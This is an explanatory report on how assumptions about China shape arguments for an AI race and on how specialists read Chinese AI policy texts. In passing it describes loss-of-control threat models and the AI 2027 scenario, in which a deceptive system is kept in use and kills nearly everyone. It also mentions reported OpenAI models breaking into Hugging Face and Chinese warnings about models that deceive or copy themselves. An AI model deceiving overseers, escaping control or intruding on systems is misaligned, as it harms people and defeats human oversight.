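# China Expertise in AI Race and AI Risk Analysis

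## How China figures in arguments about AI risk

Arguments about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence often turn on China. The United States and China have the two largest AI industries, and people who want American companies to proceed more carefully tend to meet the reply that Chinese companies would then overtake them. The American journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, set out that reply in September 2026, in the form in which he says he often hears it. It has four steps:

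1. America must slow its AI development, or it will build a machine intelligence that humans cannot control. (A claim about AI, with a recommendation attached.)
2. America cannot slow down unless China does so too. (Partly a claim about AI, partly one about China.)
3. China will not slow down. (A claim about China.)
4. So America cannot slow down. (The conclusion.)

Thompson adds that a great many very clever people in the AI industry have told him "I'm not a China expert, but…" and have then defended American strategy by appeal to China. The third step is the obvious place where such a speaker could go wrong, but the second step also has China in it. It assumes that Chinese developers are close enough behind to take the lead if the Americans pause, and that they would carry on working while the Americans waited. It also assumes something about the technology, namely that whoever gets there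 first wins a prize that the loser cannot later make good. (Whether the conclusion follows even from true premises is a separate matter.)

### What a lead in AI is supposed to be worth

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. Many writers expect AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable systems, which then do that research even better.

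*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion by what people expect to happen next. Adherents of what it calls the dominance doctrine reason that once AI does most AI research, the developer with the best systems also improves fastest, so even a small lead keeps growing. In their view, the leader can then use its systems for weapons design, cyberattack and missile defence until it can disarm its rivals with little harm to itself. Writers on the subject call a lead large enough to dominate all rivals a decisive strategic advantage. This reasoning assumes that developers can keep control of their systems.

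People who hold the extinction doctrine accept much the same timetable but reject that assumption. They expect a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, and think humanity would probably die out or never regain the power to decide its own future. This worry is a central topic of existential-risk research, which studies events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

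The four-step argument draws on both camps. Loss of control is the reason to slow down, and fear of a Chinese decisive strategic advantage is the reason not to do so alone. Amadori and colleagues also describe a replacement doctrine, whose adherents think AI will take over a large share of human work without upsetting the balance of power between states. On that view, a Chinese lead in AI would matter in roughly the same way as a Chinese lead in batteries, and the four-step argument would lose most of its urgency.

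Analysts disagree about how much a lead in AI is worth. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Thompson that the competitive trap between the two countries is real, but he doubts claims of decisive strategic advantage. He said nuclear security specialists find it very hard to accept that a superintelligence would let one country destroy another's deterrent. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report a similar argument from the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligent attacker. They also note the view that espionage would soon eliminate any lead. They themselves worry that an unfounded fear of a first strike could still make governments quick to attack.

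### Predictions that China will wake up

On 4 June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on the OpenAI team responsible for controlling superintelligent systems, released a book-length essay, *Situational Awareness*. Lawfare noted that he was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund that would bet on the essay's thesis. In his chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he predicted extraordinary efforts to compete "if and when the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] wakes up to AGI". He did not claim that China was already racing. He thought that Chinese language models at best matched those of second-tier American companies, and that American companies had made a much larger bet on the technology.

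He argued that China could already make older-generation chips, at perhaps two to three times the cost of Nvidia chips for the same performance, and that it could bear the extra cost. Electricity would be the harder constraint on the largest future data centres, since a single one might need 100 gigawatts. He thought China had the advantage here because in ten years it had built roughly as much new generating capacity as the United States has in total. American researchers had better algorithms, an advantage that might come to equal a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. But he thought security at American laboratories was so poor that Chinese spies could steal the methods or simply copy a finished model.

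The evidence on China's intentions is much thinner. Aschenbrenner expected rising AI revenues and ever larger data centres to make Beijing take AI seriously, as they would Washington. He allowed that the Chinese government might prove incompetent or stifle the industry with regulation, but he "wouldn't count on it". He also wrote, "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP", and then listed some of the Party's acts, including the internment of Uyghurs, the suppression of Hong Kong and mass surveillance. These acts are good reasons to fear what the Party would do with superintelligence, but much weaker evidence about whether it is trying to build it. None of the chapter's fourteen footnotes cites a Chinese policy document, and those that concern China deal mostly with chips and with Chinese developers' reuse of American code.

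A forecast like this is hard to test. If a Chinese plan from 2024 shows that the country's leaders were more interested in factories than in AGI, Aschenbrenner can reply that they had not yet recognized AGI's importance. Readers therefore have little way to judge how likely that recognition is or when it would come, but Aschenbrenner recommended planning as though it were certain.

His view of slowing down also differs from the one Thompson hears. He thought America might well need to pause at a critical moment, perhaps for six months, and that it could do so without Chinese agreement if it were far enough ahead, by two years rather than two months. He called an early safety treaty "fanciful", because any government that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see that a few months' delay might leave it behind for good. He wanted America to offer China a deal only once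 China could see that it had lost.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story about how superintelligence might arrive. Its writers describe much of it as guesswork. At first its China looks rather like the one that specialists describe, with a leader who prefers manufacturing and distrusts software companies. In mid-2026, in a section headed "China Wakes Up", Party hawks persuade him that he can no longer ignore the race. He begins to nationalise AI research, gathers the best researchers around a fictional company, DeepCent, and sends more than 80 per cent of new AI chips to one guarded site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. According to the summary on the AI 2027 website, that site holds about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, roughly as much as a single leading American laboratory. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights, or trained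 parameters, of the best American model.

From then on the plot follows the four-step argument. Researchers at the leading American company find signs that their newest system is deceiving them and ask to shelve it. Others object that DeepCent is two months behind and that a pause could give China the lead. But in the story, the claim that China will not slow down is false. By August 2027 Chinese leaders are interested in an arms-control treaty, but their approaches to American diplomats fail. In the darker of the two endings, the General Secretary offers "unprecedented concessions" in November in exchange for an agreed pause, partly because Chinese safety researchers have frightened him and partly because he is losing. The Americans refuse on the ground that they are winning, and the AI systems eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other ending, America slows down on its own and gives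 up its lead. China still wants a mutual slowdown, but neither government trusts the methods for checking on the other, and a treaty comes only in mid-2028, after AI systems have negotiated it.

Readers who cite *AI 2027* as a warning about Chinese ambition leave out its portrayal of a China that is later willing to bargain. *AI 2027* offers little Chinese evidence for either part of this storyline. The relevant links in its main narrative lead mostly to Western news outlets and think tanks, on subjects such as chip smuggling, state investment in semiconductors and espionage. The only sources by Chinese authors are technical papers that DeepSeek published in English. These papers are evidence of what Chinese engineers can do, but not of whether a Chinese leader would nationalise the industry or later bargain to stop.

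### The race as a recommendation to Congress

The idea of a race reached official American policy advice in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The report contains 32 recommendations, and this one is listed first among the ten that the commissioners thought most important. Under the proposal, Congress would give the executive branch authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and would direct the defence secretary to give AI supplies a national priority rating. All twelve commissioners, from both parties, voted to approve the report.

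Their definition of AGI covers systems that are "as good as or better than" humans in every cognitive domain and that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The first phrase fits AGI, but the second is close to superintelligence. The difference matters for claims about a rival, because a company that aims for human-level AI may not be aiming for anything beyond it.

The recommendation also contains no account of a Chinese AGI programme. In their introduction, the commissioners list AI with semiconductors, aviation, batteries and robotics as sectors in which China seeks self-sufficiency and global dominance. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes their judgement that the two countries are "neck and neck" in emerging technologies, with the leader varying by technology. Both statements could be true even if the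 Chinese government had never considered AGI. They describe industrial policy and general technical strength, and showing that China has a crash programme for AGI would require separate evidence.

Two commissioners, vice chair Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, continued to promote the proposal in a February 2025 interview for Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). At the time, both parties wanted to outcompete China, and neither Congress nor the Trump administration intended to regulate AI much. Rendall and colleagues cite the recommendation as one sign that a race narrative has taken hold in the United States, where technology executives have helped to spread it. They also cite President Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

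### What China specialists object to

In this report, a China specialist is someone who works from Chinese-language sources and has training or long experience in the country's politics, economy or technology. Many come from area studies, the academic study of one region through its language, history, institutions and society. These specialists generally complain that writers on AI risk rely on fixed assumptions about China to argue about something else, without checking whether those assumptions are true.

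The most common version concerns China's ambition. *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, an essay in the business magazine The Wire China, calls the AGI race a "powerful, yet misleading narrative" and contrasts Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence with a Chinese strategy built around long-term development. Sheehan gave Thompson one reason Americans might get this wrong. He said AGI has always been the reference point in the United States, so people read each new result as a sign of whether it is near. China's leaders have not been drawn to such conclusions in the same way, and their main policy, AI Plus, aims to spread AI through industry and science. If he is right, Aschenbrenner's forecast is weakest in assuming that Beijing will draw the same lesson as Washington from the same events. Rendall and colleagues, writing after the date when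 China wakes up to AGI in the *AI 2027* scenario, judged that the country "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

The opposite complaint is that some writers, especially those who hope for a treaty, exaggerate China's willingness to cooperate. In *AI 2027*, for example, a frightened General Secretary offers concessions because the logic of the story requires the losing side to want a pause. But Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and think they can piggyback on American work on alignment and security. A company that expects to get its safety methods from competitors has little reason to slow down to develop its own.

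Specialists disagree even about how committed China is to building AGI. Chorzempa calls himself an outlier because he thinks Chinese firms are more set on AGI than most people believe, and Thompson reports that those who hold the opposite view are less certain than they used to be. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), goes further and suggests that foreigners have been watching the wrong projects. It describes a project in Wuhan that supplements large models with agents that learn by interacting with their surroundings, a route to AGI that Beijing scientists proposed as early as 2021. The paper says the project drew no attention outside China but describes it as potentially far more important than DeepSeek's earlier work.

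Ambition and willingness to cooperate are separate questions. A government with no plan to build superintelligence might still refuse limits on AI that it wants for its factories, while one that was racing and falling behind might welcome a freeze. So even if the specialists who deny that China is racing to AGI are right, the claim that China will not slow down could still be true, but it needs a different kind of evidence.

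## What China expertise consists of and how scarce it is

Anyone who wants to check whether China is racing to AGI, or whether it would slow down, needs to read Chinese. They also need to know which documents carry weight, what happens to a policy after Beijing announces it, whom to ask about it, and how the technology works. Many people have one or two of these skills, and each missing skill tends to cause a different kind of mistake.

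### What a specialist knows

Learning Chinese is the slowest part of becoming a China expert. *Improving Sino-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks and other key problems* (Todd and Tse, 2018) urged people who worry about global catastrophes to consider becoming China specialists. It was written for 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, and is now online as *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*. The guide estimates that an English speaker can hold a conversation in Chinese after six to eighteen months of full-time study, but needs at least several years to learn formal written Chinese. Someone who speaks enough Chinese to live comfortably in Beijing may therefore still be unable to read a government plan.

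People who cannot read Chinese sources depend on what others choose to translate. The 80,000 Hours guide *China-related AI safety and governance* cites Jeff Ding, whose newsletter ChinAI covers Chinese AI for English readers. Ding observed that Chinese readers quickly get translations of Western reporting on AI, but English readers do not quickly get translations of Chinese reporting. An English-only reader therefore sees a small sample of Chinese writing and cannot tell how typical it is.

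A reader who understands every word of a Chinese document can still misjudge its authority. Most Chinese think tanks have some tie to the government, but the ties vary widely. 80,000 Hours notes that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology answers to the industry ministry, that most members of one security centre at Tsinghua University are retired officials, and that the Intellisia Institute is independent. An outsider who doesn't know these differences can easily mistake a professor's opinion for state policy, or dismiss a paper by people who advise ministers as merely academic.

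A dispute in 2023 depended on this kind of judgement. Some people in AI safety had read proposed Chinese AI rules, in some cases through Google Translate, and hoped that Beijing might join a treaty to limit AI. A writer living in China replied that nobody who held this hope understood the country well. The writer considered the document a list of agreeable statements that no one in China was discussing, and thought it showed at most that Beijing saw near-term AI as a threat to stability. The writer argued that regulating AI did not imply willingness to join a treaty, just as governments regulate nuclear power stations without becoming more willing to give up nuclear weapons.

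The reply was a useful warning, but its evidence was thin, and it cited no Chinese newspapers or policy documents. One reader also pointed out that Beijing might agree to a treaty without fearing extinction, since a government that sees chatbots as a threat to stability could welcome limits on American ones too. Local knowledge of this field also dates quickly, and parts of the reply are now out of date. The writer knew of only one group in China doing technical research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), but 80,000 Hours now lists university groups in Beijing and Shanghai doing safety research.

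Some Chinese local governments have announced policies on AGI, and a reader who does not know how much freedom they have could mistake such a policy for a national goal. Anyone who watched only the central government, however, would have missed the Wuhan project that CSET described.

Contacts matter because national policy-making in China is opaque to nearly everyone outside the top of the government. A published plan does not show who argued against it or whether officials take it seriously, but someone in Beijing may know. *America's China Talent Challenge* (2026), by a working group of the US-China Education Trust, reports that personal and institutional relationships are also a better guide than assessments from abroad to which topics, archives and field sites remain open. Contacts can also mislead. The writer in the 2023 dispute warned that Chinese scientists have learned which phrases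 please their Western colleagues, so a foreigner who meets only the internationally minded ones may come home too hopeful.

Finally, a specialist has to know something about AI. Thompson quotes Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who finds that Chinese researchers tend to imagine AGI emerging slowly, through robots and feedback from the physical world, while Americans more often imagine a sudden advance driven by software alone. A China scholar unaware of this difference might see "AGI" in a Chinese paper and conclude that both countries are building the same thing, or read a robotics plan and miss its connection to AGI.

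### How many specialists work on AI risk

There seems to be no proper count of the China specialists who work on AI risk, and the nearest substitute is a guess by 80,000 Hours. It put the number of people working full-time on AI governance worldwide at under 1,000, and guessed that fewer than a tenth of them, or fewer than 100 people, were trying to improve coordination between China and the West. It based that proportion on the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Partnership on AI, where three of the 60 combined staff and affiliates worked on China-related topics in October 2021.

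Two Western organisations are a poor sample of the world, and the count is now five years old. It also includes people who work on coordination but may not read Chinese, and it would omit a specialist who studies Chinese chip policy for a defence think tank. The figure gives a rough idea of the scale in 2021, but it is not a reliable count of today's specialists.

The 2018 guide offers better evidence about a smaller group, the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has close ties to AI risk research. 80,000 Hours, which helped start the movement, wrote that few members knew much about China. It wanted at least ten people who had spent at least three years living in China or studying the relevant subjects, with about four of them working on AI, so it presumably knew of fewer than ten. Organisations in the movement were already looking for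 such people and struggled to find anyone who knew both China and the movement's way of thinking. They also lacked people with connections to Chinese experts.

Most other evidence from the AI side is anecdotal. Thompson keeps hearing AI insiders volunteer that they are no China experts, but this shows only that non-experts are making the arguments. Their critics can lack expertise too. The online essay *AI Safety Needs To Get Serious About Chinese Political Culture* objects that Aschenbrenner seems to have modelled the Chinese Communist Party crudely on the Soviet Union. Its author then admits to being no more of an expert, and to having read only summaries of Aschenbrenner's argument. Someone who had spent a decade in China replied that they could not count how often they had seen people confidently share inaccurate views of the country. They doubted that anyone could critically assess even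 bestselling books on China without the equivalent of an undergraduate degree in Chinese studies.

### The supply of new specialists

The figures on Americans studying in China are much firmer. Nearly 15,000 studied there in the academic year 2011/12, according to The PIE News' *US to face “critical shortage” of expertise on China* (2026). Open Doors' *Country and Area Facts and Figures 2025* (2026), drawn from an annual survey of student exchange, gives 11,639 for 2018/19, so the number had fallen by about a fifth before the pandemic. It fell to 211 in 2021/22, during the pandemic, and had recovered only to 1,749 by 2023/24, about 0.6 per cent of all Americans who studied abroad for credit that year.

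A separate count by the American embassy in Beijing was even lower. According to Camp's *Where Will the Next Generation of China Hands Come From?*, Ambassador Nicholas Burns asked embassy staff before he left in January 2025 to find out how many American students were in China. They contacted Chinese universities and counted 1,104.

*Should young Americans study in China?* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi Jinping has invited 100,000 young Americans to China over five years, and that state media say China has already met his earlier target of 50,000. These figures are compatible with those from Open Doors, which counts only study for academic credit. Most of the trips that China has subsidised since 2023 last one to three weeks, and USCET expects them to add nothing to the supply of specialists in the short or medium term.

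USCET's working group interviewed more than 50 organisations and individuals about the causes, and it blames both governments. China has denied visas to some scholars because of their subjects, tightened censorship and, in a few prominent cases, barred foreigners from leaving. In the US, the Fulbright and Boren fellowships and several other federal programmes no longer pay for study in mainland China. Some state legislatures have restricted contact so severely that public universities have cancelled trips and stopped ordering Chinese books and datasets. Some of the lost students have gone elsewhere as universities have moved programmes to Taiwan, which received a record number of Americans in 2024/25, according to the Institute of International Education's *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students* (2026). Students can learn the language there, but they will not see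 how a mainland city carries out an AI plan.

Students also worry that time in China will keep them from getting a security clearance, and therefore a government career. Rosie Levine, who directs USCET, told The PIE News that there is no clear evidence of this, but that many students avoid China anyway. 80,000 Hours is unsure whether the worry is justified. It quotes Helen Toner of CSET warning that long stays or close Chinese contacts could make a clearance harder to get, but it also mentions Matthew Pottinger, who became deputy national security adviser after years as a reporter in Beijing. Levine says that the government "can't hire enough Americans with firsthand China experience."

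USCET predicts a critical shortage within a decade, as today's specialists retire. The organisation promotes educational exchange and wants federal funding restored, so it has an interest in predicting a shortage, although the student numbers behind the forecast come from elsewhere. More importantly, an analyst now aged 35 was probably a student when more than 11,000 Americans a year went to China. The collapse in student numbers since 2020 therefore cannot explain why so few writers on AI risk cited Chinese sources in 2024, but it will affect who is available to check such writers' claims in the 2030s.

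The student figures also leave out everyone who learned Chinese at home. In 2024/25, Open Doors counted 265,919 Chinese students in the United States, including about 120,000 in graduate programmes. Many people in American universities can read a Chinese policy document, and some of them must know a good deal about AI. But American security clearances require citizenship, and close ties to China can disqualify even citizens. 80,000 Hours advises Chinese people to think carefully about the political climate before applying for China analyst jobs at American think tanks. Part of the shortage in Washington therefore comes from limits on whom institutions may hire or are willing to trust.

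### Is the shortage a good excuse?

The shortage does not excuse most people who write about China and AI, because an essayist or a company executive can ask a specialist whether China is racing. Thompson, who also disclaims any expertise on China, spoke or wrote to a dozen specialists on China and AI within two weeks, and they sent primary sources. Several think tanks now employ such specialists. Researchers from three of them have testified before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which called for a Manhattan Project for AGI. The shortage is more serious for a government office that must follow Chinese AI every day, because it needs permanent staff.

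General China experts may not be much help. A historian of the Communist Party may have no idea whether a two-month lead in AI matters, and deserves no special deference on that question. 80,000 Hours warned in 2018 that its own community would find it hard to use advice from people who did not share its vocabulary. If an adviser needs to understand both China and AI, fewer people are suitable than the number of China experts suggests. Two people can combine their knowledge, provided each understands enough of the other's subject to notice a mistake.

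Machine translation is a stronger challenge to the claim of scarcity. Current language models translate Chinese well, so anyone can get the gist of a published text in seconds. Even older tools were useful. One reader who knew no Chinese put an essay by Yin Hejun, the science minister, through Google Translate and concluded that China wanted to speed up AI as it would any useful technology, without much interest in a machine that could do everything. That is close to what many specialists say. But the reader had found the essay through a report by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, so a specialist had already selected it.

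Language models can also help with that work by searching Chinese websites and explaining which ministry issued a document, but a user who knows little about China will have trouble telling when the explanation is wrong. Models also cannot translate what officials do not publish. USCET reports that censorship and political pressure now affect China's media, official data and universities, which makes conversations and time in the country more valuable, but fewer young Americans are getting either.

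## How specialists read Chinese policy texts

Specialists who write about Chinese AI tend to ask the same five questions to judge the authority of a Chinese document, although no manual explains how to do this.

1. Who issued the text? It may come from the Party leadership, a ministry, a standards committee, a company or a single professor.
2. What rank does that body have? The Communist Party stands above the government, so a decision by its Central Committee outranks anything from a ministry.
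3. Does the text bind anyone? A regulator can punish a company for breaking a rule, but nobody can break an essay.
4. Which phrases are new? Chinese officials reuse approved wording for years, so a small change can be the most informative part of a long document. To notice it, a reader has to know the earlier texts.
5. Who acts on it? A plan has had little effect so far if no ministry has set a deadline, no regulator tests for compliance and no company has changed a product.

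### The ranking of documents

The main kinds of text run roughly as follows, from the highest rank to the lowest.

| Kind of text | Who issues it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Party plenum decisions | The Central Committee, at its full meetings | Party and government officials, as political instructions |
| Five-Year Plans | The national legislature, following the Party's proposals | Government bodies at every level |
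| State Council plans, such as AI Plus | The cabinet | Ministries and provinces |
| Ministry rules | Regulators such as the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which writes and enforces most rules on algorithms and generative AI | Companies, by law |
| Technical standards | Committees such as TC260, which writes national cybersecurity standards | Often nobody on paper, but companies in practice if a regulator tests against them |
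| Articles in Party journals and newspapers | Editors and individual authors | Nobody |
| Scholars' essays and remarks | Individuals | Nobody |

A speech by Xi Jinping ranks near the top in authority wherever it appears. Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, regularly prints his speeches alongside articles by much less important people, so specialists cannot judge an article's authority from the journal's name alone.

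A document's rank is also a poor guide to its practical force. Companies aren't fined for ignoring a plenum decision, but failing to meet a technical standard can keep a product off the market. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, pointed out in July 2025 that developers must file a model with the CAC and meet its standards before they can legally launch it. Technical standards therefore help determine which chatbots Chinese people can use, even though they are in the lower half of the table.

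Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected Chinese statements on extreme risks but did not rank them. They list a paper by Peking University computer scientists alongside a TC260 document. The scientists thought an intelligence explosion would by default end in catastrophe, but their paper binds nobody. The TC260 document carries more practical weight, though it only tells companies to watch for long-term risks, such as models that can deceive people or copy themselves. Wasil and Durgin also explain that they looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their list shows that such worries exist in China but not how common they are.

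Scholars' remarks can still matter, because some reach China's leaders. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* borrows Matt Sheehan's phrase "world of ideas" for the intellectuals who inspire and frame Chinese policy. Zilan Qian traces one possible case in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. In 2024 Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Lab, described fusing generalist and specialist models as a path to AGI. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 then called for general-purpose and industry-specific models to advance in parallel. The similar wording does not prove influence, but some scientists do have access to the leadership. Zheng Nanning, a professor who has his own theory of AGI, briefed the Politburo in April 2025 at a session that Xi chaired.

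Most scholars' essays never get that far, and translation can make them look more official than they are. The scholar Di Dongsheng compares China's open-source models to Mao's strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside". The English title of his essay, *China's AI Strategy*, could easily lead a hurried reader to mistake his interpretation for a government plan.

### 通用人工智能: AGI or general-purpose AI

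The usual Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, combines 通用 ("general" or "general-purpose") with 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence"). It can also describe AI that is useful for many things. A government that promotes 通用人工智能 may therefore have named human-level intelligence as a goal, or it may only want a versatile tool.

Qian argues that in 2017 one could safely assume that Beijing used 通用人工智能 to mean general-purpose AI, but that this assumption is no longer safe in 2026. The new Five-Year Plan calls for China to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence" (通用人工智能), and in the next sentence it calls for work on general-purpose large models (通用大模型). Since the plan treats these as separate tracks, the two terms probably have different meanings.

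Other recent texts support Qian's reading. In January 2026 the Party's main newspaper, People's Daily, printed *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is watching superintelligence"), a conversation between a commentator and an AI ethicist (Peng and Zeng 2026). The commentator mentioned 通用人工智能 and superintelligence together, which would be odd if the first term meant only a versatile chatbot.

Qian's argument settles the translation but is much weaker evidence of China's intentions. The verb in the plan is "explore", and the sentence contains no date, budget or responsible ministry. The translation alone does not establish whether the plan points to a race, and Qian warns against using such words to measure China's determination. Chinese laboratories can do what Americans would call recursive self-improvement without using the term. In September 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute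 described a "self-evolving closed loop" that found more than 100 new neural-network designs in two days. In February 2026 the company MiniMax reported that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. Neither used the Chinese phrase for recursive self-improvement, so a search for it would have missed both.

A search for "AGI" also turns up a lot that has nothing to do with human-level AI, such as Shanghai's AGI Bar. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian examined Way to AGI, a Chinese site that has had more than two million visitors. Only two of its hundreds of documents were about AGI as a concept, and both were by the same author. Much of the rest was advice on making money from chatbots.

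### 安全: safety or security

English speakers usually distinguish safety, which is about accidents and malfunctions, from security, which is about enemies. Chinese uses 安全 for both. On 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi called on people to 确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控, a sentence quoted in Qiushi's website commentary *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026) ("Let AI, this swift horse, run both fast and steadily"). It has at least two possible translations:

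- "Ensure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable." This sounds like an instruction to engineers, who should build systems that do not malfunction and that people can stop.
- "Ensure that AI is secure, reliable and controllable." This sounds more like an instruction to officials, who should guard against hackers, hostile propaganda and foreign suppliers.

An American who reads the first version may see a partner for safety research, while one who reads the second may see a state tightening its control. The last adjective, 可控 ("controllable"), is also a term in industrial policy, so it does not settle which reading is right. The June 2026 essay *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI gets, the more we need what?") (Yang, 2026) uses 自主可控, "independent and controllable", for technology that does not depend on foreigners.

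The context favours "safe", since Xi also said in the speech that AI must always remain under human control. But he did not necessarily have extinction in mind. Two days later, a commentator on Qiushi's website explained the sentence and gave the risks as biased algorithms, filter bubbles and the misuse of data. Xi may well have meant both safety and security, which are the same word in Chinese.

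Colville's analysis for the China Media Project shows how this ambiguity can mislead people who want cooperation. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a pledge on 人工智能安全, translated in their English version as "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thought the pledge showed a "strong similarity" between Chinese and international thinking on catastrophic risks. Colville thought a set of CAC standards published in March 2025 was a better guide to what the signatories meant, partly because ten of them had contributed to it. The standards list 31 main 安全 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values" such as undermining national unity.

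He then asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models recommended none and returned stock statements about the government's good work. Alibaba's model named some, but its answer also included praise for the government's efforts. One question put to three models is a small test, but it checks the companies' products as well as their promises.

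Sheehan, Singer's colleague at Carnegie, argues that Chinese policymakers have begun to include international worries, especially existential risk, in what they mean by 安全. Colville is more sceptical, but the two positions are compatible. The 2024 TC260 document quoted by Wasil and Durgin contains both the warning about deceptive and self-copying models and an instruction to companies to suspend users who enter illegal or "unhealthy" text three times in a row. The drafters evidently thought both belonged under 安全. Jack Clark of Anthropic has written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". That may be true of some risks, but the Chinese list is longer and political risks come first.

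### 智能爆发: explosion or burst

In English, an "intelligence explosion" is the runaway progress that recursive self-improvement might bring. Chinese has a close equivalent, 智能爆炸, in which 爆炸 is the ordinary word for a bomb exploding. The financial column *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究* ("Existential risk and frontier AI research"; Yu, August 2026) used the term for a stage in which automated researchers make ten years of progress in one year or less.

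爆发 can mean an eruption, an outbreak or a sudden surge, so 智能爆发 can mean either an intelligence explosion in the technical sense or just a burst of progress. An official who uses the phrase in the technical sense has accepted a particular theory of how AI could escape human control, while one who uses it in the looser sense has said only that AI is advancing very fast. The difference became important in November 2026, when the phrase appeared in Qiushi.

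### The Qiushi article of November 2026

Qing Yuan published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") on 16 November 2026. In a passage about dangers that cross borders, after listing deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, Qing Yuan writes that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan adds that during an 智能爆发 ("intelligence explosion"), AI might develop goals that people did not expect, and there might even be major 安全 ("safety" or "security") risks that threaten human survival.

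The journal belongs to the Central Committee, and its editors are unlikely to print anything the leadership would find unacceptable. But the byline gives no post or institution, so it is probably a pen name, and it is hard to know whose view the article represents. The article is not a decision, so no official or company has to act on it.

In this sentence, 安全 is closer to "safety" than "security", because the danger comes from the AI's own goals. Later in the article, Qing Yuan uses the same word for national security. The technical reading of 智能爆发 has some support, since Qing Yuan also describes advanced agents that keep evolving by themselves, but the warning about human survival is present in either translation. Qing Yuan uses no term for AGI or superintelligence.

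Earlier texts help to show what was new in Qing Yuan's. In July, after OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, Qiushi's website published Zhong Yan's (2026) commentary *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"). Zhong Yan wrote that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk, but attributed the warning about human survival to Elon Musk and also cited the AI scientist Yann LeCun's doubts. Four months later, in the printed journal, Qing Yuan made the claim about human survival directly, without attributing it to any foreigner.

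In an October interview, the French AI policy expert Nicolas Miailhe noted that China had already included loss of control in version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September (Zhang Yong, 2026, *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*, "Miailhe: what should we do if AI has a 20% chance of destroying humanity?").

*Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), reports that Sheehan considers the article the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The post also gives a more cautious reading, that the journal was expressing its own view and that policy has not changed. Both may well be right, because Sheehan's point is about language rather than policy. If editors so close to the leadership can print such a warning, Chinese officials can probably discuss the subject more openly than before, even if none of them has yet proposed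 any action.

There are good reasons to treat Qing Yuan's warning about human survival with caution. The article's most authoritative wording comes from Xi, whose call to keep AI under human control reappears almost word for word in the part on remedies, but the survival warning has no such backing in the article. Other influential people have different worries. Minister of State Security Chen Yixin published an essay on AI's dangers on 13 September. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* that Chen put deepfakes and influence operations first, followed by cyber threats, and did not mention human extinction. A minister's essay is better evidence of the security services' priorities than a journal article under a pen name. Yang's June essay, in Qiushi's sister journal, dismissed the idea of AI as "digital life" and warned that fears of machines replacing people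 could lead to strategic misjudgement.

Anyone who quotes only the sentence about survival will also miss that the article's remedies have little to do with it. Qing Yuan does not call for a slowdown, a pause or a limit on model size, and wants to leave industry room to experiment, so a government could agree with all the recommendations and still build more powerful models as fast as it can. The article recommends working through the United Nations and a new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Qing Yuan blames unnamed countries' export controls and exclusive clubs for the lack of progress on harder subjects, including military AI and joint risk assessment.

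The last question is who has acted on the article, and by early December there was little sign that anyone had. On 27 November the journal's website repeated the warning in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"), a shortened version of the article that added no policy. On 1 December People's Daily published *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* ("Speed up building a safe and controllable system of AI development") by Zhang Hongshi (2026), the head of a provincial academy. Zhang quoted Xi and mentioned systems getting out of control, but not human survival. Two weeks is too short to conclude that the phrase has failed to spread. Stronger evidence of a change in policy would be a State Council plan that repeats the phrase, or a CAC requirement that developers test for the danger.

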